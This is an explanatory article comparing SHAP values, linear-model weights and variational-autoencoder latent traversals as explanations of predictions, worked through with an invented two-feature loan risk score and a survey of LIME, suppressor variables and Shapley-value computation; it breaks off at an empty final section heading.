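# SHAP values, linear weights and variational autoencoders compared as explanations of predictions

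## What do these three kinds of explanation set out to explain?

A predictive model is a rule, usually learned from past data, that turns a description of a case into a prediction. The description consists of features, the model's input variables. For a loan applicant, these might include income, current debt and late payments, and the prediction might be a score for the risk of default. A person can work through some models by hand, but others, such as neural networks, combine their features in so many steps that nobody can tell from the model itself why it produced a given score. The field of explainable artificial intelligence builds tools for such cases. Three of them, SHAP values, linear weights and variational autoencoders, work in quite different ways.

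SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), splits a prediction among the features. Each feature receives a number, called an attribution, which is its average effect on the prediction over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. A linear model already has one weight per feature, which is the change in output per unit of that feature. If the model is not linear, an analyst can fit a linear model that imitates it, called a surrogate, and show the surrogate's weights. The surrogate may imitate the model on all inputs or only near one input, as in the widely used method LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that compresses data into a few hidden variables, called latent factors, and generates data back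 from them. In a latent traversal, the analyst changes one latent factor step by step, feeds the generated cases to the predictive model and shows how the prediction changes.

### A risk score with two features

A small invented model makes the difference concrete. A lender scores applicants on two yes-or-no features: D is 1 for an applicant with high debt and 0 otherwise, and L is 1 for an applicant with a late payment and 0 otherwise. The score is

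f = 10 + 20D + 10L + 20DL

The last term is an interaction that adds 20 points only for applicants with both problems. Suppose that each feature equals 1 with probability one half and that the two are independent. The four kinds of applicant are then equally common, and their scores of 10 (neither problem), 20 (late payment only), 30 (high debt only) and 60 (both) average 30. The applicant who wants an explanation has D = L = 1 and scores 60.

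| Method | What the user would see | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | High debt 30, late payment 20 | How the score changes with each feature, across all applicants |
| SHAP values | High debt +17.5, late payment +12.5 | How the two features share the 30 points between this applicant and the average |
| VAE latent traversal | Generated applicants in sequence: neither problem, score 10; high debt only, 30; both, 60 | How the score moves as one kind of applicant turns into another |

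The model is not linear because it includes an interaction, so the weights in the table come from the linear surrogate that best fits the score over all four kinds of applicant. The sequence of applicants is only an illustration, because a real sequence would depend on which latent factors a particular VAE had learned.

High debt gets 30 in one row and 17.5 in another because the weight is a rate and the SHAP value is a share of one particular gap. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, make the same point about LIME, whose coefficients are slopes and not contributions. Before comparing LIME with SHAP, they multiply each LIME coefficient by the feature's distance from its average, which puts it on the scale of a SHAP value. Readers can also mistake a SHAP value for a rate. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022)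 warns that a positive SHAP score for a feature does not necessarily mean that increasing the feature would increase the prediction. The traversal gives the user cases and scores rather than a number per feature, so the user has to work out which change mattered.

### One prediction or the whole model

An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. The weights in the table are global because every applicant would get the same two numbers. The SHAP values are local, and an applicant with high debt but no late payment would get different ones. LIME's weights are also local, though they look just like the weights of a global model.

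A VAE can provide global or local explanations. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) builds explanations from latent factors trained to have a large effect on a classifier's output. For a global explanation, a user watches how the generated data change as each factor varies. For a local one, the user looks up the factors' values for the input in question.

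A test that compares global weights with SHAP values for one person changes both the method and the scope of the explanation, so it may not be possible to tell from the result which change made the difference.

### The model or the world

All three methods describe a model. If a lender's scoring model gives late payments too much weight, a correct explanation will still show late payments raising the score. According to *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024), such methods can reveal information primarily about the trained model, secondarily about the data behind it, and to a much smaller extent about the process that produced the data. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues built this distinction into their method by deriving explanations from the classifier's output rather than from the true classes.

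*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), an analysis of business research, traces the confusion between claims about a model and claims about the world to a shift in wording that authors rarely make explicit. The sentence "high debt raises the predicted risk" is about the model. Without the word "predicted", it becomes a claim about borrowers, and the explanation alone is not adequate evidence for that.

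*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) points out that a bank's model is itself part of the world, because the bank uses it to decide who gets a loan. An applicant who learns that high debt raised their risk score has therefore learned part of why the bank refused them, but not whether paying off the debt would make a default less likely.

The data can also affect an explanation through the method used to produce it. To measure how much a feature matters, SHAP requires a prediction for an applicant whose value on that feature is unknown, so the analyst has to fill in a value. Marginal SHAP draws values without regard to what is known about the applicant, while conditional SHAP draws values that fit the known features. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, describe the choice as a tension between being "true to the model" and "true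 to the data". The two methods agree in the lender's example because debt and late payments are independent, but they usually would not agree for real applicants.

A VAE depends even more on data, since it learns its factors from a dataset. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues note that any dataset can be used, not only the one the classifier was trained on, but the explanation then covers the aspects of that dataset that are relevant to the classifier. Two analysts could explain the same lender's model with VAEs trained on different groups of applicants and get different factors, even if neither made an error.

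### Fidelity and human judgement

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, not how convincing it looks. Suppose an explanation attributes all 30 of the applicant's extra points to high debt. A loan officer might find this convincing, since debt is widely known to be risky. But an applicant with the same debt and no late payment scores 30, half as much, so the explanation leaves out the late payment's large effect on the score.

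*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on the automatic evaluation of explanations and sorts their measures into 41 groups. It keeps these measures separate from tests on people because an explanation can be technically correct without seeming plausible to humans, or the reverse. It also warns that someone judging an odd-looking explanation by eye cannot tell whether the fault lies in the explanation method or in the model. A person who dismisses such an explanation may therefore be rejecting an accurate report of a bad model.

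Simulatability falls somewhere between the two kinds of test. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Testing this requires human participants, but their predictions are checked against what the model actually does, so the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer automate the idea by using a fixed formula to rebuild predictions from an explanation. They measure how close these predictions come to the model's own output and, separately, to the real outcomes. This avoids a user study, but they acknowledge that the formula measures what can be extracted from an explanation, not what a person would understand.

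Which explanation people prefer is a separate question, because a user may like one that does not help with prediction, or do better with one that is tedious to read.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

The word "baseline" has two unrelated meanings in the literature. It can mean the reference input, which is the input or set of inputs from which an attribution is measured, or the comparison method, against which an experiment tests another method. A single paper can use both meanings. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, use the word both for the weights they compare with SHAP and for the value they subtract from a feature when they calculate an attribution. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study, a baseline is sometimes an input filled with zeros or averages and sometimes the condition in which analysts get no explanation.

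Confusing the reference applicant with the comparison method is a serious mistake because they affect different things. The applicant in the example has 30 extra points to explain relative to the average applicant, but 50 relative to an applicant with neither problem, who scores 10. The attributions must therefore add up to a different total when the reference changes, even though the model stays the same. Changing the comparison method leaves every attribution the same and affects only what an experiment can show.

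A VAE can be either an alternative to SHAP or a component of it. To compare the two, an experimenter may give some participants latent traversals and others SHAP values and test which group predicts the model's outputs better. When a VAE is used inside SHAP, it generates plausible values for the missing features, SHAP uses them to compute ordinary attributions, and the user sees no latent factors. A paper with both "SHAP" and "VAE" in its title may therefore not compare them. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, cites work that combines Shapley values with VAEs to handle features that depend on one another. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues excluded variants that need generative models from their study because such variants often do not suit systems that must respond within milliseconds.

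### Which comparisons exist

Researchers have compared SHAP with linear weights far more often than any other pair, but mostly by way of LIME. Some of this work involves no users. Selbæk and Hammer ran their test on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME when numerical features are replaced by ranges. Other studies put the two methods in front of people:

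- *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* included user studies of SHAP against LIME and another attribution method, DeepLIFT.
- *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested how well users understood the two kinds of explanation and predicted the model from them.
- *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) added Anchor, a method that explains a prediction by a short list of rules.
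- *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) divided its participants into seven groups, among them one for LIME, one for SHAP and one with no explanation.

LIME's weights come from a local surrogate, so none of this settles how SHAP compares with the weights of a model that is linear to begin with. Xie and Al-Moubayed come closer. They trained a linear classifier to read sentiment from the internal activity of a small language model, GPT-2 Small, and compared its weights directly with SHAP values. (Their features come from a sparse autoencoder, which despite the name is a different device from a VAE.)

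The main evidence comparing linear weights with latent traversal is Hase and Bansal's experiment, which tested LIME and a method they call Decision Boundary. They adapted Decision Boundary from traversals of image generators. It shows a series of small edits to an input that changes the model's prediction, but it uses no VAE, and the experiment did not test SHAP. In related work on chest X-rays, *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) introduced a method that uses an autoencoder to show how an image would have to change for the prediction to rise or fall. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists assessed 240 predictions, each explained once by that method and once by traditional attribution methods.

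The comparison between SHAP and VAEs has the least evidence. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared their own VAE traversals with LIME and a version of SHAP for neural networks, using one classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s. These methods cover all three kinds of explanation, or close relatives of them, but the comparison consists of pictures that the researchers interpreted themselves. Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026), in *From Embeddings to Exploration*, tested a VAE-based tool with 16 computer scientists. They compared it with a static two-dimensional map of the data, so the study provides no evidence of how the tool would fare against SHAP or LIME.

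No published study appears to have given the same users SHAP values, linear weights and VAE traversals. *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019) comes closest. In two surveys, 200 people each rated explanations from LIME, from Grad-CAM (which highlights the image regions that most affect a classification) and from a generative model that altered a face until the classification changed. However, Grad-CAM is not SHAP, and the model that generated the faces was a generative adversarial network. The paper also used a VAE for skin lesions, but the participants did not rate those explanations. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) does not make the full comparison either. It used LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual explanation, which shows how an input would have to differ to get another prediction.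 It sensibly added the counterfactual because otherwise a preference for LIME or SHAP might mean only that people had picked the better of two poor options.

User studies are scarce in general. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 7% of papers that propose methods for counterfactual explanations evaluate them with users. Comparing SHAP, weights and VAEs therefore means combining studies that each compare two methods, and their results can't simply be chained together. If SHAP beat LIME on text in one study and LIME beat a traversal on tables of personal data in another, it would not follow that SHAP beats the traversal on either kind of data.

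## What do the weights of a linear model tell a user?

If a lender scores applicants with a linear model, the weights and a constant are the whole model, and anyone who has them can compute every score by hand. A lender that uses a neural network may instead show the weights of a linear surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the network. This list of weights looks the same, but the score it implies may differ from the applicant's real score.

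### Weights and contributions

A linear model with n features computes

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

Each weight wᵢ describes the effect of changing feature i alone. The size of a raw weight depends on the feature's units, so it doesn't measure the feature's importance. Suppose a lender's score rises by 2 points for every thousand dollars of debt and by 8 points for every late payment. Ranked by weight, late payments come first. If the lender records debt in tens of thousands of dollars, the weight on debt becomes 20 and debt comes first. In single dollars, the weight is 0.002. Every applicant gets the same score in all three cases.

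One way to stop the weight depending on the feature's units is to multiply it by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. The result is called the standardised weight. If the standard deviation of debt is $5,000, a weight of 2 per $1,000 and a weight of 0.002 per $1 both give a standardised weight of 10. However, the standardised weight depends on who applies, so a lender whose applicants all owe similar amounts would get a smaller one from the same model.

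The contribution of a feature to one prediction is

wᵢ × (xᵢ − mean of xᵢ)

For an applicant who owes $18,000 where the average is $10,000, debt contributes 16 points, whether it is measured in thousands of dollars (2 × 8) or in dollars (0.002 × 8,000). The contributions of all the features add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, and for a linear model marginal SHAP gives the same contributions. An applicant who owes $10,000 gets a contribution of zero from debt, although the weight is still 2 points per $1,000. The weight therefore shows how the score would change if the debt changed, while the contribution shows how far an applicant's debt moves the score from the average.

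Many classifiers called linear, such as logistic regression, pass the weighted sum through a curve to get a probability. Each weight gives the exact change in the sum (the log-odds) when its feature rises by one unit, but the resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability. One extra unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%.

### A linear surrogate of the risk score

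For the two-feature risk score, f = 10 + 20D + 10L + 20DL, a linear surrogate has to average over the interaction. High debt adds 20 points for an applicant without a late payment (from 10 to 30) and 40 points for an applicant with one (from 20 to 60). Half the applicants are in each position, so the weight that minimises the squared error is 30. A late payment adds 10 or 30 points, which averages 20. A constant of 5 then brings the average score to 30, as it should be, and the surrogate is

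5 + 30D + 20L

The linear model gives the four kinds of applicant 5, 25, 35 and 55 points, while the model being explained gives them 10, 20, 30 and 60, so the linear model is off by 5 points each time. For the applicant with both problems, the contributions are 30 × (1 − 0.5) = 15 and 20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10, which add to the average of 30 to make 55. The missing 5 points are the part of the interaction that two average effects cannot represent.

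Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, even the best additive summary of a model loses all the variance that comes from interactions, so a better choice of weights would not help. In this example, interactions account for only about 7% of the variance in scores, but a user who sees just the weights cannot learn that a late payment counts against an applicant with high debt three times as much as it does against anyone else.

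The surrogate's weights also depend on the applicants, so they can change even when the lender's model doesn't. If only one in ten applicants had a late payment, the weight on high debt would be 22 instead of 30, because the 40-point jump would apply to few people.

### How LIME produces its weights

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, whose surrogates are local. For the applicant with both problems, it works like this:

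1. Describe the input in terms a person can read. For a text these are the words it contains, for an image its patches, and for this applicant the two problems.
2. Perturb the input. LIME switches some of these components off at random to make altered copies. Here a copy can have both problems, high debt only, a late payment only, or neither.
3. Query the model. It scores these copies 60, 30, 20 and 10.
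4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The formula is exp(−distance²/σ²), called the kernel, and σ is the kernel width. Suppose the width is such that each changed feature halves a copy's weight. The four copies then count 1, ½, ½ and ¼.
5. Fit a sparse linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues select a fixed number of features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, and then find the weights of the selected features by least squares. With both features selected, the fit gives high debt 33.3 and late payment 23.3.
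6. Show the user these weights.

Such a list can help a user find flaws that an accuracy figure doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the held-out posts. LIME's weights for one post showed that the prediction rested on words from the headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

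LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the components chosen in step 1. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of weights on image patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned images as retro, because the tone is not specific to any one patch.

The public version of LIME for tables adds a complication, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse in detail. By default it cuts each numerical feature into four ranges with equal numbers of training cases, and a weight then belongs to a statement such as "debt is between $8,000 and $12,000". This weight is not a slope. If the model is linear, Garreau and von Luxburg prove, it equals the true weight times the distance between the typical value in the applicant's range and the average of the typical values in the other ranges. That makes it more like a contribution. (Selbæk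 and Hammer had slopes to convert because they switched the ranges off.)

Garreau and von Luxburg show that a feature the model ignores gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. But the choice of ranges can also give a near-zero weight to a feature that the model does use. When they explained a linear model with five ranges per feature instead of four, the input fell into the middle range on every feature, the distances cancelled, and all the weights came out near zero.

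### What the kernel width and the penalty do

The kernel width decides how much the distant copies count. For the applicant with both problems, it changes the surrogate as follows:

| Kernel | Weight of high debt | Weight of late payment | Surrogate's score for this applicant (model: 60) | Surrogate's score for an applicant with neither problem (model: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | 40 | 30 | 60 | −10 |
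| Each changed feature halves a copy's weight | 33.3 | 23.3 | 57.8 | 1.1 |
| Very wide | 30 | 20 | 55 | 5 |

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that LIME without a penalty reduces to removing one feature at a time when its kernel is extremely narrow. Here, removing the high debt lowers the score from 60 to 20, and removing the late payment lowers it from 60 to 30. When the kernel is extremely wide, every copy counts equally, and the result here is the global surrogate again. Each of the three pairs of weights is the correct solution to a different least-squares problem.

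Researchers disagree about which width to use. For tabular data, the default is three quarters of the square root of the number of features. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) objects that this exceeds 1 with two or more features and is too wide to count as truly local. Garreau and von Luxburg find the default satisfactory and advise large widths, because narrow ones make the weights erratic. In their tests on wine data, the weight of one feature changed sign as the width varied, so the same feature could appear to a user to count for or against the same prediction, depending on the width.

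*OptiLIME* (2020) found that a narrower kernel makes the surrogate fit the model better near the input but makes its weights less stable from run to run. In a simulation in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), narrower kernels also showed a known pattern more clearly. But the paper notes that there is no widely accepted criterion for setting the width when the pattern is unknown, as it usually is when someone needs an explanation. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that choosing the width is especially hard when there are many features.

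Looking for a correct width may be a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat the neighbourhood as part of the definition of an attribution and ask researchers to report it with the result. A narrow kernel is also not necessarily more informative. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, point out that a feature can be highly relevant to a prediction and still get a low weight from LIME if small changes to it make little difference. If a lender refuses everyone who owes more than $20,000, a narrow kernel would give debt almost no weight for an applicant who owes $60,000.

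The penalty is a separate setting. LIME's software commonly fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which adds a constant times the sum of the squared weights to the error it minimises. This shrinks every weight towards zero, more strongly when there is less data. With 16 equally weighted copies of the applicant, four of each kind, a penalty constant of 1 would shrink the global weights from 30 and 20 to 24 and 16. With 5,000 copies, the default number for tables, it would shrink them by less than a tenth of a percent. Garreau and von Luxburg accordingly found no visible effect of the penalty at ordinary widths.

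But if the kernel is narrow, even 5,000 copies can have almost no combined weight. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) showed this in *GLIME* for images, where the default width is 0.25. If an image has 20 patches, a copy missing one patch gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy missing half of them gets about 10⁻⁷⁰. The penalty then dominates the fit, so the linear model's weights shrink towards zero and depend heavily on the random draw of copies. When Tan and colleagues ran LIME twice on one image, with 16,384 copies each time, the two explanations had a similarity below 0.4, where 1 means identical.

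A small LIME weight can mean that the feature has little effect or that LIME's settings have shrunk the weight. When Selbæk and Hammer rebuilt predictions from LIME, the results came much closer to the model's own predictions after they rescaled the weights, which suggests that much of the information remains after shrinking. A user who sees only the list of weights can't rescale them.

### Are the weights of a linear model transparent?

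None of these settings matters if the model is itself linear. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that linear models don't deserve their reputation for being easy to interpret. They become hard to interpret when features are correlated.

Suppose a lender gets each applicant's debt from two credit bureaus whose figures almost always agree. A model with weights of 2 and 0 on the two figures makes practically the same predictions as one with weights of 1 and 1, or of 5 and −3. All three fit the data about equally well, so a slightly different training sample or fitting method can shift weight from one figure to the other. Ridge regression tends to split the weight evenly, while Lasso tends to keep one figure and drop the other. With weights of 5 and −3, a reader might conclude that a higher debt at the second bureau makes an applicant safer.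 The separate contributions of the two figures to a prediction are just as arbitrary. When the bureaus agree, though, the contributions add up to 2 times the debt's distance from the average in all three models, so it is safer to read such features as a group.

LIME's weights for tabular data are less prone to this, because LIME draws each feature's value independently when it perturbs the input. But this also means it queries the model on applicants whose two debt figures are wildly inconsistent, so the weights partly reflect the model's predictions for unrealistic applicants.

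A linear model can also give weight to a feature that carries no information about the outcome. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two channels of a brain recording. One picks up the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the disturbance. The best linear model subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. The weights are equal in size, although the second channel contains none of the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

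In a second example from the same paper, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. Its correlation with the class is 0.04, against 0.83 for the informative channel, but combining the two raises the correlation to 0.92. The two-to-one ratio is partly due to units, because the uninformative channel varies much less (the example's parameters give it a standard deviation of about 0.4, against 1.8). After standardising, its weight is less than half the other's but still far from zero.

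*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age, although blood pressure rises with age. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and the risk depends only on the excess over normal. The best model then subtracts half the age from the reading. If the average patient is 50 with a reading of 125, a 30-year-old with the same reading gets a contribution of 0 from blood pressure and +10 from age. The +10 is correct, because a reading that is average for the whole group is 10 points too high for a 30-year-old, but it makes it look as if being young had raised the risk.

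So contributions have this problem too, and it can have serious consequences. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues note that in a hiring model, a weight on a protected attribute such as sex may serve to remove that attribute's influence from other features. An auditor who treats any weight on sex as proof of discrimination could force the employer to delete the term that corrects for that influence.

As a remedy, the 2013 paper also proposes replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. In the blood pressure example, the model's output does not vary with age, so age gets zero. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same result for a two-feature classifier, and *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations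 in the Functional Connectome*, a study of brain connections, reports these covariances in place of its raw weights. However, a feature that the model ignores will get a nonzero covariance if it is correlated with one that the model uses, and nobody can recompute a prediction from covariances. They can therefore help a scientist find where a signal is, but they don't show an applicant how the lender arrived at a score.

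The number of weights can also be an obstacle. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to comprehend it, "even if individual weights can be inspected". The usual answer is to show only the largest few, but Amparore and colleagues point out that LIME's user has to choose how many in advance, with no guarantee that the number is right. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) prefer to group features, such as related symptoms, and report one number per group. They propose this for a different kind of score, but it suits linear contributions well because these can be added together. It also solves the problem of the two credit bureaus. A short list can still contain suppressors, however. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues grant that sparse models leave fewer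 features to investigate, but any feature that remains may be there to cancel noise.

A linear model's weight correctly describes how the output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. In the blood pressure example, age has a weight of −0.5, so adding ten years to the patient's age without changing the reading lowers the output by 5. This result does not depend on a random seed or kernel width. The suppressor examples are consistent with it, since they refute only the inference from "the model gives age a weight" to "age is related to the disease". But people usually want more from a weight, because real patients do not age ten years with their blood pressure unchanged. If the reading rises by the normal 5 points per decade, the output is the same at every age, even though the model uses age to compute it.

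The weights of a surrogate are exact only for the surrogate, not for the model it approximates. A user who sees weights of 30 and 20 for the lender's risk score also needs to know that the surrogate misses the real score by 5 points, which the weights don't show. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can estimate how well its surrogate fits the perturbed copies and show the user this estimate with the weights.

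## What does a SHAP value measure?

The linear surrogate of the lender's risk score gives the applicant with both problems 55 points, 5 below the real score of 60. SHAP values leave no such gap because they divide the whole difference between the applicant's score and a reference score, such as the average of 30, among the features. Computing them requires a rule for dividing the difference and a way to score an applicant from only some of the features. The rule has not changed since 1953, but researchers still disagree about how to do the scoring, and the choice of method can determine whether a feature the model ignores gets any credit.

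### Dividing a prediction among the features

Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, credits Lloyd Shapley with introducing the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to evaluate a player's prospects in a game with several players. It can divide a team's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is in the team. For a predictive model, the features are the players and the prediction is what they earn. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* discusses three earlier methods that used the Shapley value in this way. It named the approach SHAP and showed that LIME and several other methods produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number per feature.

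Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are available. With n features in all, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i, including the empty set. The square bracket is the change in expected output when feature i is added to S. The fraction in front of it is the share of all n! feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. The SHAP value is therefore the average change that feature i makes over all the orders in which an analyst could reveal the features.

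For the applicant with both problems, v(none) is the average score of 30. If the analyst reveals only the high debt, the score could be 30 or 60, depending on the late payment, so v(D) = 45. If the analyst reveals only the late payment, it could be 20 or 60, so v(L) = 40. With both, v = 60. Two features can appear in two orders:

| Order | Credit to high debt | Credit to late payment |
|---|---|---|
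| Debt first | 45 − 30 = 15 | 60 − 45 = 15 |
| Late payment first | 60 − 40 = 20 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 17.5 | 12.5 |

Each problem adds 5 points more when it comes second than when it comes first, because the interaction makes having both problems worse than the sum of their separate effects.

### Why average over all the orders?

Either row of the table would also account for all 30 points. The argument for the average is that no other rule has all of these properties:

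- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(all) − v(none).
- Symmetry: two features get equal attributions if they change v by the same amount whatever else is available.
- Null player: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

We can check the example using additivity. The risk score is the sum of a linear part, 10 + 20D + 10L, and an interaction, 20DL. In the linear part, high debt adds 10 points relative to the average and the late payment adds 5. The interaction adds 20 points to this applicant's score and 5 points on average, and by symmetry each feature gets half of the 15-point difference, or 7.5. The totals are again 17.5 and 12.5. Additivity also implies that the SHAP values of a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, are the averages of the trees' SHAP values.

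Lundberg and Lee started from a different list of properties, and their main addition is consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination of the other features, its attribution must not fall. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee considered redundant, does not follow from the properties on their list. A rule that always reveals the features in one fixed order satisfies all of those properties, yet for a product of three yes-or-no features it can give practically all the credit to whichever feature comes last.

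Sundararajan and Najmi's more serious objection is that the properties constrain the function v, not the model. Suppose a model adds 20 points for high debt and 20 for a late payment, but half of all applicants have high debt and only one in ten has a late payment. An applicant with both would get 10 points for the debt and 18 for the late payment, although the model treats the two alike. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, find it reasonable, since the value further from its average moves the prediction further from the average. That seems right for explaining why this applicant differs from others, but it means that two features the model treats alike can have different SHAP values.

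The uniqueness result also depends on features being either present or absent. If a feature can move gradually from its reference value to its actual value, infinitely many methods satisfy the four properties. One is integrated gradients, which moves all the features together in a straight line and adds up their effects along the way. It can divide a prediction differently from the Shapley rule without either being clearly wrong. For the cube of x₁ + x₂, with values of 5 and 1 and a reference of zero, Sundararajan and Najmi calculate that integrated gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 for x₁ and 36 for x₂, while the Shapley rule divides it into 170 and 46.

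### What two numbers cannot show

The linear surrogate's contributions of 15 and 10 fell 5 points short, and SHAP gives half of the missing points to each feature. The contributions now add up, but a user still cannot tell from them that the features interact. A purely additive model, 35D + 25L, would give this applicant the same score of 60, the same average of 30 and the same two SHAP values. But without the late payment, the applicant would score 30 under the lender's model and 35 under the additive one.

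A SHAP value may not even show whether removing a feature would raise or lower the prediction. Lundberg and Lee used a sickness score of 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. Measured from a patient with neither symptom, each symptom of a patient with both gets a SHAP value of 1, the average of 5 (if it is added first) and −3 (if it is added second). If the fever went away, the score would rise from 2 to 5, although a reader might expect it to fall because the fever's SHAP value is positive.

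### SHAP values of a linear model

In a linear model there is no interaction to divide. Suppose that v(S) replaces each missing feature by values drawn without regard to the available ones, as marginal SHAP does. Then

v(S) = w₀ + (sum of wⱼxⱼ for features in S) + (sum of wⱼ × mean of xⱼ for the others)

When feature i joins the set, the term wᵢ × mean of xᵢ becomes wᵢxᵢ, and nothing else changes. The difference is the same in every order, so the average over orders is simply

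φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − mean of xᵢ)

This is the feature's contribution in a linear model. The constant added to these values is the mean prediction. (Lundberg and Lee's corollary gives the model's intercept instead, which must be a slip, because the values would then not add up to the prediction.) The identity holds even if the features are correlated, as long as the missing values are drawn from the marginal distribution. Anyone who has a linear model and the feature averages therefore learns nothing new from marginal SHAP, and its values have the same problems as linear contributions. In the earlier blood pressure example, the SHAP value for the 30-year-old's age would also be +10.

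### How software computes the values

The number of sets S doubles with every feature, and 30 features already produce more than a billion. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced for use with any model, avoids going through the orders by turning the calculation into a weighted linear regression. It looks for the numbers φᵢ that minimise

Σ k(S) × [v(S) − v(none) − sum of φᵢ for features in S]²

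with the weights

k(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which in practice forces the regression to match the average and the actual prediction exactly.

In the lender's example, each one-feature set has a weight of ½. Without a constraint on the sum, the regression would fit both sets perfectly with 15 for high debt (45 − 30) and 10 for the late payment (40 − 30). But the two numbers have to add up to 30, and these fall 5 points short. Since the weights are equal, adding 2.5 to each gives the smallest error.

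This is the same kind of regression that LIME uses, with a particular kernel and no penalty. LIME's kernel gives more weight to copies close to the original, whereas with ten features the Shapley kernel gives a set of one feature the same weight as a set of nine, and 70 times the weight of a set of five. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's own settings as heuristic and show that these do not in general reproduce Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues trace the regression back to a 1988 paper in game theory, and Lundberg and Lee mention that they came across the parallel while preparing their manuscript.

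When a model has many features, KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of the possible feature sets, so its results are estimates. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, it needed fewer model evaluations than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy.

*ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes TreeSHAP as a specialised version for decision trees, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. TreeSHAP is faster because only the features on the path to a leaf determine whether an input ends up there. The algorithm can therefore work through the leaves instead of all the sets of features, and then add the results over the trees.

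Deep SHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks, applies the Shapley rule to one layer at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi show that its values can therefore depend on how the network arranges a calculation. For example, if a network multiplies three features that all equal 1, and their reference values are all 0, the values are ¼, ¼ and ½ if it multiplies the first two features first, and ½, ¼ and ¼ if it multiplies the last two first. Applying the Shapley rule to the whole network gives each feature ⅓.

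### What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

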